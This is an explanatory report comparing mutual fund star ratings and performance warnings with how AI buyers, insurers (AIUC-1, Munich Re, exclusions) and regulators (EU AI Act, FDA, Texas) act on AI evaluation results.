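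Under the old method, when a style did well, its funds gained stars and investors sent them money. The managers spent much of this money on stocks they already held. Mutual funds owned about a quarter of the US stock market by the early 2000s, so their purchases pushed prices up. This raised the funds' returns, and investors sent more money. High ratings predicted returns over the following months well, partly because investors had acted on them, but prices later fell back.

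Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Ratings-Driven Demand and Systematic Price Fluctuations*, measured the loop before and after the June 2002 change. Their test strategy bought the styles whose ratings had recently risen most and bet against those whose ratings had fallen most. It earned about 0.9% to 1.0% a month before the change and was unprofitable afterwards. The average monthly gap in flows between the styles that attracted the most and least money fell from 3.3% to 1.4%, and the gap in returns between the best and worst styles fell from 5.5% to 3.0%.

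Investors followed the number of stars about as closely as before, even though five stars had changed from meaning "among the best US stock funds" to meaning "among the best funds of this style". The experiment works because the ratings changed while investors' reaction to them stayed the same.

Much else happened in financial markets around 2002, so comparing the years before and after Morningstar changed its rating method would be weak evidence of the change's effect. Morningstar changed the method only for US stock funds, so Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Discontinued Positive Feedback Trading and the Decline of Return Predictability*, also looked at markets and funds that the change should not have affected. Momentum strategies, which buy recent winners and bet against recent losers, became less profitable in the United States. By the most cautious estimate, their returns fell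 by 0.24 percentage points a month more than those of other strategies. They showed no such decline abroad. The tendency of winning funds to keep winning also weakened among US stock funds, with no significant change among foreign stock funds or US funds that hold other assets. These effects appeared within months of the new method's introduction. Morningstar had announced it in February 2002, partly because managers complained that they lost stars whenever their style was out of favor.

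These price effects are compatible with Reuter and Zitzewitz's finding that extra money had almost no effect on a fund's later returns. They studied single funds that gained a little more money than close rivals, whereas the price effects came from many funds of the same style buying the same stocks at the same time. Because of these effects, tests of ratings that use data from before mid-2002 may overstate how much a fund's record revealed about its manager, particularly over short periods.

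### Month-end prices near a threshold

When a slightly higher rank brings in millions of dollars of new money, fund managers have a reason to raise their rank artificially. A fund calculates its value from the closing prices of the shares it holds. Just before the market closes, a manager can buy more of a stock the fund already owns, which can push up the closing price and so the value of the whole holding. This practice, known as portfolio pumping, is illegal.

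Kim looked for it in US stock funds from 1990 to 2018. For each month, he estimated each fund's rank on the second-to-last trading day and then compared returns on the last. Funds close to a star threshold gained 1.44 to 1.67 percentage points more, in annualized terms, than funds about ten percentile places away. The one-day difference is a small fraction of that. About a third of the extra gain disappeared on the next trading day, as one would expect if the prices had been artificially high.

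Several details suggest deliberate buying. The effect was stronger in funds that hold small and medium-sized companies, whose prices are easier to move. Stocks that belonged mainly to funds near a threshold rose most in the last half hour of trading. Kim also repeated the test with false thresholds, reversing Morningstar's method by ranking funds within styles before June 2002 and against all others afterwards. The effect disappeared, which makes it hard to argue that funds near a threshold simply hold stocks that tend to rise at the end of the month. But Kim inferred the practice from prices and holdings and did not observe the managers' orders.

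Reuter and Zitzewitz had also looked for manipulation and found none. They checked whether unusually many funds landed just above the thresholds and whether the same funds stayed there from month to month. Both results can be right, because managers can try to raise their rank without being able to control it precisely, especially since their rivals on both sides of the line may be doing the same. Kim's result is then evidence that the stars distort behavior, but it doesn't necessarily make the earlier comparison of funds just above and below the line unfair.

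### The standard warning

Fund companies in the United States may advertise past returns if they include a warning. According to *Selling the Outlier* (Taha, 2015), the industry's regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires them to state that past performance does not guarantee future results, that investors can lose money, and that current performance may differ from the figures in the ad. The companies may choose their own words as long as the meaning is clear.

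Fund companies also choose which funds to advertise. Taha cites a study of ads in *Barron's* and *Money* in which the advertised stock funds had beaten others with the same objective by almost 6% over the previous year. In a later article, *Exploiting Pre-Existing Beliefs* (2019), Taha adds that these funds attracted 20% more money than similar funds without ads. Such advertising may reach fewer people than these studies suggest. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed a random sample of fund ads and found that ads focused on performance were generally not common. It also found it unclear how much investors rely on them, since many take advice from professionals.

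Researchers can test the warning more directly by showing it to only some people. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010) did this in *Worthless Warnings?*, using ads for funds with strong records. According to CBS News' *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?*, some participants saw no warning and others saw one that varied in prominence. People who had read the SEC's warning said they were just as likely to invest as people who had seen no warning, and they expected the same returns.

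Taha's later explanation is that readers assume advertisers mention only what is relevant to the purchase. A large past return at the top of an ad therefore implies that past returns matter, and merely denying that they guarantee future returns does not remove that implication.

For a series of experiments in *Fooled by Success*, Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen asked 167 people to imagine investing a $1,000 tax refund in one of two funds. The funds had the same average return, but one fund's returns rose every quarter and the other's followed no pattern. Participants saw 4, 7 or 11 quarters of results, with or without the SEC's warning. The warning made no difference to their preference for the rising fund, which averaged 5.60 after 4 quarters, 6.13 after 7 and 7.04 after 11 on a nine-point scale where 5 meant no preference.

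Most participants who were shown the warning had noticed it, and 81% recognized it afterwards. Asked what it meant, participants agreed most with the statement that past performance is "a helpful but uncertain indicator" of the future (7.02 out of 9). They tended to reject the statement that past performance is completely irrelevant (4.29).

Johnson and colleagues regard this as a misapplication of the warning, because they hold that fund returns are essentially random. But for star ratings, "helpful but uncertain" is close to the truth. Participants who read the warning this way are wrong only if they think the record helps a lot, and they can't tell from the warning how much it helps. The warning would be equally true of a rating that was right nine times in ten and one that was barely better than chance. The UK AI Security Institute's statement that its tests are not safety certificates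 has the same limitation, because it rules out one reading but people still have to guess how informative the results are.

### Wordings that worked

The same researchers then wrote a blunter warning. It stated that, according to scientific research, "mutual funds cannot perform any better than luck" and that their past performance is therefore irrelevant. They showed 120 people an ad for a single fund with one of three warnings. Willingness to buy averaged 6.59 out of 9 with the SEC's existing text and 6.36 with the SEC's proposed longer version, a difference that chance could easily explain. The average fell to 5.68 with the blunt warning. Moving the warning from the bottom of the ad to the top had no effect on willingness to buy.

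In another test, 70 people compared a fund that showed eight quarters of positive returns with one that showed four. Those who read the SEC's text preferred the longer record, with an average of 4.89 on a scale where 4 meant no preference. Those who read the blunt warning were close to indifferent, at 4.23. When asked to divide $1,000 between the funds, the first group put $604 into the fund with the longer record and the second group put in $541, but this difference was not statistically significant. In a sample this small, only a large difference would have been. Some preference for the longer record is also reasonable, because luck averages out over time.

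More basically, the blunt warning overstates the evidence, since past performance does predict future performance a little. A regulator that required it would be correcting one exaggeration with another. Mercer and colleagues tested a stronger warning that is more accurate, which Newall and Parker reprint in *Improved Mutual Fund Investment Choice Architecture*. It told readers not to expect the results to continue, mentioned studies showing that past winners generally don't outperform later, and added that "Strong past performance is often a matter of chance." Mercer and colleagues concluded that such a warning would be much more effective than the SEC's.

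Newall and Parker tested a message that told people what to look at instead of past performance. They asked 1,003 people to choose one of four funds. The most expensive charged 2% a year and had earned 8%, while the cheapest charged 0.5% and had earned 2%. Participants knew that the funds followed similar strategies, and the cheapest carried the largest bonus. Only 12.3% chose it after reading the SEC's warning. Another group read that some people go by past performance but that "funds with low fees have the highest future results." In this group, the share who chose the most expensive fund fell from 43.1% to 28.4%, and 20.7% chose the cheapest, though about four in five still turned it down.

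A single choice gives people no opportunity to learn from their mistakes. Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton (2021), in *Persistence is futile*, had 1,600 people choose between two funds 60 times, with each choice standing for one month. They generated the returns as follows:

fund's return = stock index's return that month + random noise − fee

The noise was equally large for both funds and averaged zero, so last month's winner had no better prospects than last month's loser. Only the fees differed, by 0.6 percentage points a year for the index funds and one point for the actively managed ones. Participants saw both funds' returns after every choice and received a bonus of $1 for each 10% they earned. The warning stayed on the screen throughout. The share of choices that went to the cheaper fund was:

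| Participants and funds | No warning | SEC's warning | Message about low fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced investors, index funds | 86.4% | 83.5% | not tested |
| Experienced investors, active funds | 79.2% | 78.4% | 91.0% |
| People who had never invested, index funds | 65.9% | 66.3% | 89.4% |

The SEC's warning again made no significant difference overall. It may have harmed people who knew little about finance, since those with low scores on a financial quiz chose the expensive fund more often when they saw the warning. In all three experiments, participants tended to choose whichever fund had just done better. Practice helped only slightly, raising the share of choices that went to the cheaper fund by 5 to 10 percentage points over the 60 rounds.

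By contrast, the message about fees nearly eliminated the difference between experienced investors and beginners. It worked partly because it gave participants the answer, which the researchers had designed the game to make correct. It also worked much better here than in Newall and Parker's test, where the expensive fund's far better record made it more tempting. Both experiments used small sums and people recruited online, who may pay more attention to a sentence on a screen than people investing their savings do. Still, the comparison between warnings is fair because all the participants faced the same task. They changed their choices when told about a better predictor, but not when told that the one they were looking at came without a guarantee.

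Palmiter and Taha (2012), in *Mutual Fund Performance Advertising*, call on the SEC to require at least a stronger warning and to consider bringing back its ban on advertising performance. Taha describes a milder precedent in the rules for other products. If a weight-loss ad features someone who lost 50 pounds, the Federal Trade Commission generally expects the company to disclose how much its customers typically lose. A note that the result is unusual is generally not enough, because the commission doubts that such notes prevent deception. An ad for a five-star fund could follow the same rule by disclosing that 14% of funds that once held five stars earned them again over the next ten years.

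## How AI buyers and insurers act on evaluation results

Fund flows show directly how investors use ratings, but most of the evidence about AI buyers comes from interviews, in which they describe themselves as far more cautious than fund investors are. Insurers have less room for caution because they must price next year's losses with little evidence besides tests.

### What practitioners report

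For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they use benchmarks. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All 19 used scores to compare models, and bad scores carried more weight than good ones. One engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, whereas a high score rarely got a model released.

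In research, a better benchmark score was often enough. The leader of one AI team said that journals and conferences reject papers whose methods don't beat the benchmark. People who worked on products wanted more evidence. A software developer had never seen anyone decide for or against a launch because of a benchmark, and a scientist at another company became nervous whenever colleagues proposed to launch based on one.

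Their reason was that a benchmark can rank models without showing whether any of them is good enough. One engineer imagined a legal benchmark on which every model scores 70% to 80%. A buyer could pick the best one and still not know whether to rely on it or wait for a model that scores 95%. Safety was even harder to judge. A policy researcher thought it feasible to compare two models' risks but much harder to say how risky either one is, because people will use a model in ways the test doesn't cover. The scientist who disliked benchmark-based launches couldn't use public safety benchmarks at all, because the company had its own definition of safety. Most of the product and policy staff therefore ran further tests on their own tasks, tried the model out by hand or brought in trial users.

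These practitioners say they treat a benchmark result as enough reason to drop a weak model or publish a paper. Dropping a weak model resembles the best use of fund star ratings, which is to avoid one-star funds.

But Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that people may describe their decisions as more careful than they are. Participants in Johnson and colleagues' fund experiments called past performance a "helpful but uncertain" guide, yet they preferred the fund with the rising record. Most of the 19 participants in Hardy and colleagues' study build or study models, and few buy finished products for a bank or a hospital.

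*The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports a similar pattern among eight computer scientists, who all distrusted the public leaderboards that rank language models but still used them to narrow down the candidates. Colleagues' recommendations had more influence on the final choice.

### Scores and sales on a marketplace

The closest thing to fund-flow data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models and publishes how much its customers use each model. Those customers are mainly companies that build applications, and they can switch models by changing one line of code.

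Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, matched these records with benchmark results and estimated an equation of this form:

ln(model's share / share of free and unmatched models) = θ × capability − λ × ln(price) + other known factors + error

Capability is a composite of many benchmark scores, measured in standard deviations across the paid models. The estimate of θ, the sensitivity of use to capability, was 2.74, so a model one standard deviation more capable than another attracts about 15 times as much use at the same price (e^2.74 ≈ 15). An advantage of a tenth of a standard deviation brings about 32% more use. Customers were most sensitive to capability in programming, where θ was 3.0, and least sensitive in trivia, where it was 0.5 and not clearly distinguishable from zero.

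This response is comparable to the raw gap in flows between five-star and one-star funds, most of which the stars did not cause, though it looks much stronger than anything in the fund studies. A programmer can try two models in an afternoon and keep the one that writes better code. If customers choose this way, use would rise with benchmark scores even if no customer had looked at one. Zhang and colleagues use the scores to measure quality, and they calculated the composite themselves, so customers never saw it.

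Other marketplace data suggests that buyers care about things benchmarks don't measure. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same scores, yet consistently accounted for less than 30% of the text that customers processed. In the earlier *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) described customers who used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini cost less than half as much and scored 72.9% on a coding benchmark, against Claude's 60.4%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because for much of the period OpenRouter offered only a free trial version of Gemini with a cap on use.

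No published study appears to separate the effect of an AI score from the quality behind it, as Reuter and Zitzewitz did for fund stars, and the marketplace studies don't cover safety scores. *The Trust Paradox* lists the effect of leaderboards on actual choices as a subject for future research. The data for such a study may already exist. Artificial Analysis, which supplied the benchmark results to Zhang and colleagues, rescales its overall index whenever it revises the underlying benchmarks. A model's published score can then change while the model stays the same, much as fund ratings did in June 2002. Usage in the following weeks would show how much customers respond to the score itself. The study would still leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, which mostly buy outside these marketplaces and are probably the most likely to ask for safety evaluations.

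### Why insurers rely on tests

An insurer usually starts with past claims when setting a price. If one driver in 20 makes a claim each year and the average claim costs $4,000, the expected cost is $200 per driver, and the insurer adds its expenses and a margin. Insurers have hardly any past claims for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as issuing refunds with little supervision. AgentInsured, a website about this market, reports that the market has no standard rates and that insurers are building their pricing models from a very small number of policies.

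Any claims history that insurers collect will also become outdated quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that a typical leading model lost half of its share of OpenRouter's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year, mostly to newer models from rival developers. OpenRouter's customers switch more easily than most, but an insurer that waits for a few years of claims will still learn mainly about models that few people use anymore.

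The insurer also knows less about the system than the company that wants the policy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wants governments to license independent organizations to verify AI systems. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that such verification, together with auditable standards, would turn AI underwriting "from guesswork into engineering." The Edinburgh Futures Institute proposes lower premiums for companies whose systems are well validated and monitored. Both proposals use evaluations in place of the claims records used in older kinds of insurance, which works only if systems that test well also cause fewer losses.

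### AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs policy

The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has built its business on this idea. It launched in July 2025 with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that now has about 50 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Companies that meet the standard receive a certificate they can use to get insurance.

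Some AIUC-1 requirements call for tests. Clause D002, cited by the startup newsletter Why You Should Join, requires a company to have independent third parties check its agent for hallucinations, or made-up answers, at least every three months. Other requirements concern records and disclosure. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, companies must keep logs of what the system did and tell users when they are dealing with an AI. For cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, they must "implement or document" safeguards. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society. The certificate may therefore provide the least test evidence about the most serious harms.

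A company first decides which of its agents to certify. AIUC then helps it fix whatever falls short of the standard. According to the auditing firm Schellman, AIUC also runs the technical tests itself. These include prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the agent reads) and attempts to extract private data or make the agent misuse its tools. Finally, an auditor such as Schellman examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Sensiba, another auditor, says this includes reviewing the code, configuration and logs of the system in use. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* says the whole process takes roughly 4 to 10 weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months if the company has the agent retested at least every three months.

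On 11 February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices, announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. The policy covers what the company's voice agents do when customers deploy them, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. TBPN's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks, and that traditional insurers back it.

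ElevenLabs reported that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and concluded that the tests confirmed the agents' "robustness for enterprise deployment." But it did not publish how many tests the agents failed, so outsiders cannot calculate a harm rate. The number of tests measures only how much effort went into looking for failures. ElevenLabs also did not name the insurers or give the policy's limit. In the same announcement, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, said that leading insurers were confident enough in the approach to offer cover, but the announcement did not quote any insurers.

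ElevenLabs' platform powers more than three million voice agents, which its customers build for purposes such as support, sales and scheduling. ElevenLabs estimates that an agent built on its platform is up to 75% of the way to its own certificate, and the customer must do the rest. A company that hears that ElevenLabs' agents are certified should therefore not assume that the certificate covers its own agent. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent" and leaves the choice to the vendor.

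The retests shorten the gap between the test and the use it is supposed to predict. But an agent could switch to a different model in the three months between retests, since one leading model lost half its revenue share on OpenRouter in about that time. Zeltser tells buyers to ask for the latest retest because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

According to Why You Should Join, systems that the audit finds safer get better insurance terms, and the owners of riskier ones must fix them before they can buy a policy. This is reasonable if the systems ranked safer in the audit are also safer in use, but nobody knows whether they are. Neither AIUC nor the insurers behind it appear to have published any claims data for certified systems, including how many are insured, how many claims their owners have made or how much the insurers have paid. Without those figures, outsiders cannot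 check how well the certificate predicts a system's behavior in use.

### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates, sells the insurance and accredits the auditors. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, a critic of the scheme, who argues that this combination creates conflicts of interest at every step. If AIUC made a test stricter, it could end up issuing fewer certificates and selling fewer policies. The auditors also have a conflict of interest, because each vendor chooses its own auditor and may prefer one that promises a quick and easy review.

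Zeltser's closest precedent is the credit rating agencies, which also take payment from the companies they rate. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. This is awkward for AIUC, which according to TBPN modeled its standard partly on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies.

AIUC's founders answer that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because AIUC itself would bear losses on the agents it certifies. Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk" and that insurers can often insist on specific precautions. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance on related grounds. Safety auditors chosen by developers have a reason to please them, whereas an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money.

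How well this answers the objection depends on who pays for losses. Traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy, but neither they nor AIUC appears to have published how they divide the losses. Suppose a certified agent causes a $1 million loss. If AIUC carries half the risk, it loses $500,000 and has a strong reason to test strictly. If it only earns a fee for each policy it sells, the insurers pay the whole $1 million and AIUC keeps its fee.

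Even then, AIUC would have a reason to test honestly, because it would suffer if insurers stopped backing its policies. But the rating agencies also had reputations to protect before 2008. The insurers that pay the claims have good reason to check whether the tests predict losses, and they will have the data to do so. Buyers could trust the founders' reply more if the insurers published what they found.

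### Performance guarantees

Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), sells cover called aiSure that depends more directly on measured error. Typically, a company that sells an AI system promises its customers a certain level of accuracy and compensates them if the system falls short, and Munich Re covers that compensation. Examples listed by the podcast Data Science Conversations include a credit card fraud detector with a 99.9% guarantee and a system that finds faults in solar panels with a 100% guarantee.

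A 100% guarantee means that every error leads to a payment, not that anyone expects a perfect system. An insurer can price the guarantee if it knows roughly how many errors to expect. Another client, Barker, uses AI to value luxury goods offered as security for loans. According to Munich Re, Barker pays the difference when a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re covers this promise. If Barker values a watch at $50,000 and it turns out to be worth $40,000, Barker owes the lender $10,000. The insurer therefore needs to know how large the errors are as well as how common.

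According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the quality of the model and the stability of its performance determine the premium. In outline, the calculation is

premium = Σ (probability of each error rate × payment at that rate) + margin for uncertainty + costs

where Σ is the sum over all the error rates the system might have during the policy. Tests on past cases show which error rates are likely. Stability matters because the guarantee has a threshold. Suppose two models each make errors in 2% of cases over a year, and the seller must pay compensation for any month in which the rate exceeds 3%. The first model has an error rate of 2% every month and never triggers a payment. The second has a rate of 1% in nine months and 5% in the other three, which also averages 2%, but the seller pays three times. An insurer that looked only at the average would charge both the same.

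The insurer Mosaic now sells a version of this cover with a limit of €15 million. Dennis Bertram, its head of AI underwriting, told The Royal Gazette that the threshold for each risk depends on the model and on what the seller has promised its customer. Mosaic says its underwriters look at the model itself and how people use its outputs, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*.

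This kind of insurance has a large advantage over a policy based on simulated attacks, because it pays out on the same error rate that the test measures. A card company eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, so after a few months everyone can compare the promised error rate with the actual one. In the ElevenLabs case, the tests count responses to staged attacks, while the insurer pays for customers' financial losses, and the link between the two is an assumption.

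Past error rates can still mislead. Slides from a Casualty Actuarial Society reinsurance meeting (2023) describe two ways this happens. In covariate shift, the inputs change. For example, a fraud detector trained on purchases in shops may start to receive mostly online ones. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes. Data Science Conversations gives the example of an AI system for valuing houses that lost more than $300 million because it failed to adjust when the same houses fell in price. An insurer can allow for some drift in its margin for uncertainty, but a test on last year's sales can't show how large that margin should be.

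### Insurers that exclude AI losses

Other insurers have decided not to price the risk. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from corporate policies, as The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports. P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, an industry newsletter, adds Hamilton and Philadelphia Indemnity to the list. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion removes cover for any claim arising from the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity." On a plain reading, a company could lose cover for a claim that arose from a supplier's use of AI. The exclusion applies to policies that protect directors, professional advisers and people who manage others' money.

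Smaller insurers can now easily exclude AI losses too, because Verisk, whose standard forms much of the US industry uses, introduced an optional exclusion in 2026 for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence" under general liability policies. Jones Day's *Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) tells policyholders to expect potentially widespread adoption. The law firm also notes that other policies may still cover some AI failures, such as cyber or property insurance, which might pay when a company's logistics software breaks down and interrupts its business.

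AIG told regulators in Illinois that generative AI is a broad technology and that claims from it will probably increase. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* describes a more specific fear, that many losses will occur together. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. The expected cost is $10 million. If the claims are independent, the chance that they exceed $20 million is well below 1%, so the insurer can plan for its costs. But if all 1,000 customers use the same model and the claims come from a single flaw in it, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of $1 billion in claims. The expected cost is still $10 million, but the $1 billion loss could bankrupt the insurer.

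Evaluations help insurers estimate average losses more than they help with the risk that many customers have losses at once. A good test result may lower an insurer's estimate of the chance of a serious flaw, but any flaw the test misses is present in every copy of the model. Insuring more customers of the same model then adds to the possible loss without spreading the risk. An insurer might therefore reasonably exclude a system that has tested well. An absolute exclusion applies whatever the test results, so a company with one in its policy must buy separate cover if it wants its evaluations to affect its insurance.

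Insurers' interest in AI exclusions was still growing in July 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), although some insurers may charge an additional premium instead. How far the exclusions spread will depend partly on what customers accept when they renew. CSIS doubts that private insurers alone can manage catastrophic losses that strike many companies at once. It wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop like the one in the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents.

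## How regulators give evaluation results legal effect

When a law attaches a consequence to an evaluation result, companies and officials have to act on the result even if nobody knows how well it predicts a system's future behavior, whereas a buyer or insurer who doubts a test can disregard it. In the European Union, a satisfactory assessment lets a company sell an AI system, and evidence about one model can reduce the outside testing that its successor needs. In Texas, testing can protect a company that the state sues. California only requires large developers to publish what they found. A test that predicts poorly does more damage when its result determines what companies may sell than when they only have to disclose the result.

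### Permission to sell in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, as amended, applies to companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act's main duties before sale concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others are standalone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas).

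Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the developer) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system and the company's procedures meet the EU AI Act's requirements. These include requirements for risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. The declaration and mark are a certification in the full sense because customers and authorities rely on them.

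For most stand-alone systems, the provider does the whole assessment itself. Biometric systems need an outside examiner, called a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the official technical standards. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's existing approval process.

The Act requires providers to test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they chose beforehand to suit its intended purpose, but it sets no pass mark itself. A company selling software that screens job applications, for example, might decide that the software must agree with experienced recruiters in 95% of cases, and that its error rate for women may be at most one percentage point higher than for men. If the software passes, the company can declare that it meets these requirements, and it must state the accuracy in the instructions. Where the provider assesses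 itself, nobody outside the company has to approve the thresholds or the test data before the sale, though an authority can object later that 95% was too low or that the test applications looked nothing like real ones.

The assessment stays valid until someone substantially modifies the system, which then needs a new one. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. For example, the company needs a new assessment if it replaces the language model inside its screening software, a change it had not planned for in the first assessment, and accuracy falls below what the Act requires. It also needs one if it starts selling the software as a tool for choosing whom to dismiss.

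These rules deal with changes to the system, but the conditions of use can change while the system stays the same. For instance, applicants might start using AI to write their applications in a style the software favors. The Act relies on monitoring to deal with such changes. Providers must collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life and report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. A notified body's certificate also expires, after at most four years for a stand-alone system and five for one in a product. Both limits are much longer than the 12 months of an AIUC-1 certificate.

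The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these high-risk requirements, so nobody has to meet them yet. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems in products from 2 August 2028, which gives the EU's standards committee time to publish the standards that explain how to comply. Until those standards are published, it is hard to judge how demanding the tests will be.

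### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for planned changes. A company normally needs a new authorization before making a change to a medical device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which companies want to retrain often. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI software.

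In the plan, the company describes the specific changes it intends to make and assesses their benefits and risks. It also sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each new version. For example, a plan for software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new brands of scanner, provided that the new version still detects at least 92% of strokes in a separate test set and raises no more false alarms than before. The company could release a version that meets both conditions without going back to the FDA, but the plan wouldn't cover a version that detects only 90% of strokes. Using the software to look for tumors would need a new application.

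The FDA therefore doesn't treat the first version's results as proof that later versions are safe. It authorizes a plan for updates in advance, and each new version must pass its own test. This works only if the test reflects how the software performs on real patients, and companies have had to recall some devices that the FDA had authorized. The method suits stroke software because it does one task and doctors usually find out who had a stroke. A developer would struggle to write such a plan for a general-purpose language model, since the next version may gain abilities that nobody planned.

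### Lighter duties for "similarly safe" models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including the language models behind chatbots. Developers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and people losing control of a model. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

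Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. In a statement printed with the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties on systemic risk.

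Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers release a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must normally have independent evaluators test it, in addition to their own staff. They can skip the independent evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than what the code calls a safe reference model. Developers make this comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for the exemption on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons.

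A model can serve as the reference for a given risk if it meets all of these conditions:

- It was on the market before the code's publication, or it has been through the code's full risk assessment, its risks were found acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report on it.
- The developer has enough insight into its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models, and for others if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
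- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

- After working through the ways in which the model could cause harm, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for this risk.
- On relevant "light-weight benchmarks" that are at least state of the art, all its scores are equal to or lower than those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
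- The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. A web version of the European Commission's chapter adds that the benchmarks must cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk.

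A developer whose model qualifies still has to do its own full assessment and justify the comparison to the AI Office. But it does not have to bring in outside evaluators before release or give them free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the updated report that it would otherwise have to send the AI Office every six months for its most capable models. It does not have to publish a summary of its report either. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do everything it skipped.

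Comparing models is a reasonable basis for lighter duties, because it is easier to show that a new model is no more capable than an old one than to show how dangerous either is.

But the benchmark condition concerns what a model can do. A stronger tendency to misbehave counts against the model only if the developer knows about it or has other reasonable grounds for concern. Outside evaluators might find a difference that the developer missed, but the developer may now leave them out. Equal benchmark scores may also be weak evidence of equal risk. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), who used a language model to sort 194,955 benchmark questions by the EU's risk categories, argue that established benchmarks were not designed to measure systemic risks.

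The reference model may itself have had little scrutiny, since a model on the market before July 2025 can qualify without having gone through the code's assessment. Once a new model has qualified as similarly safe, the wording does not appear to stop the developer from using it as the reference for the next one. Suppose each of ten successive models scores one point higher than the last, and the developer dismisses each gain as minor. The tenth would score ten points more than the original reference, and the developer would not have needed an outside evaluator to test any of them. The AI Office could object, but only if it noticed the cumulative increase.

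### A defense in court in Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on 1 January 2026. Among other things, it bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, though licensing agencies can impose some extra penalties. The attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice to fix a violation before suing. After that, a court can impose penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for each it could not. The penalty for a continuing violation can reach $40,000 a day.

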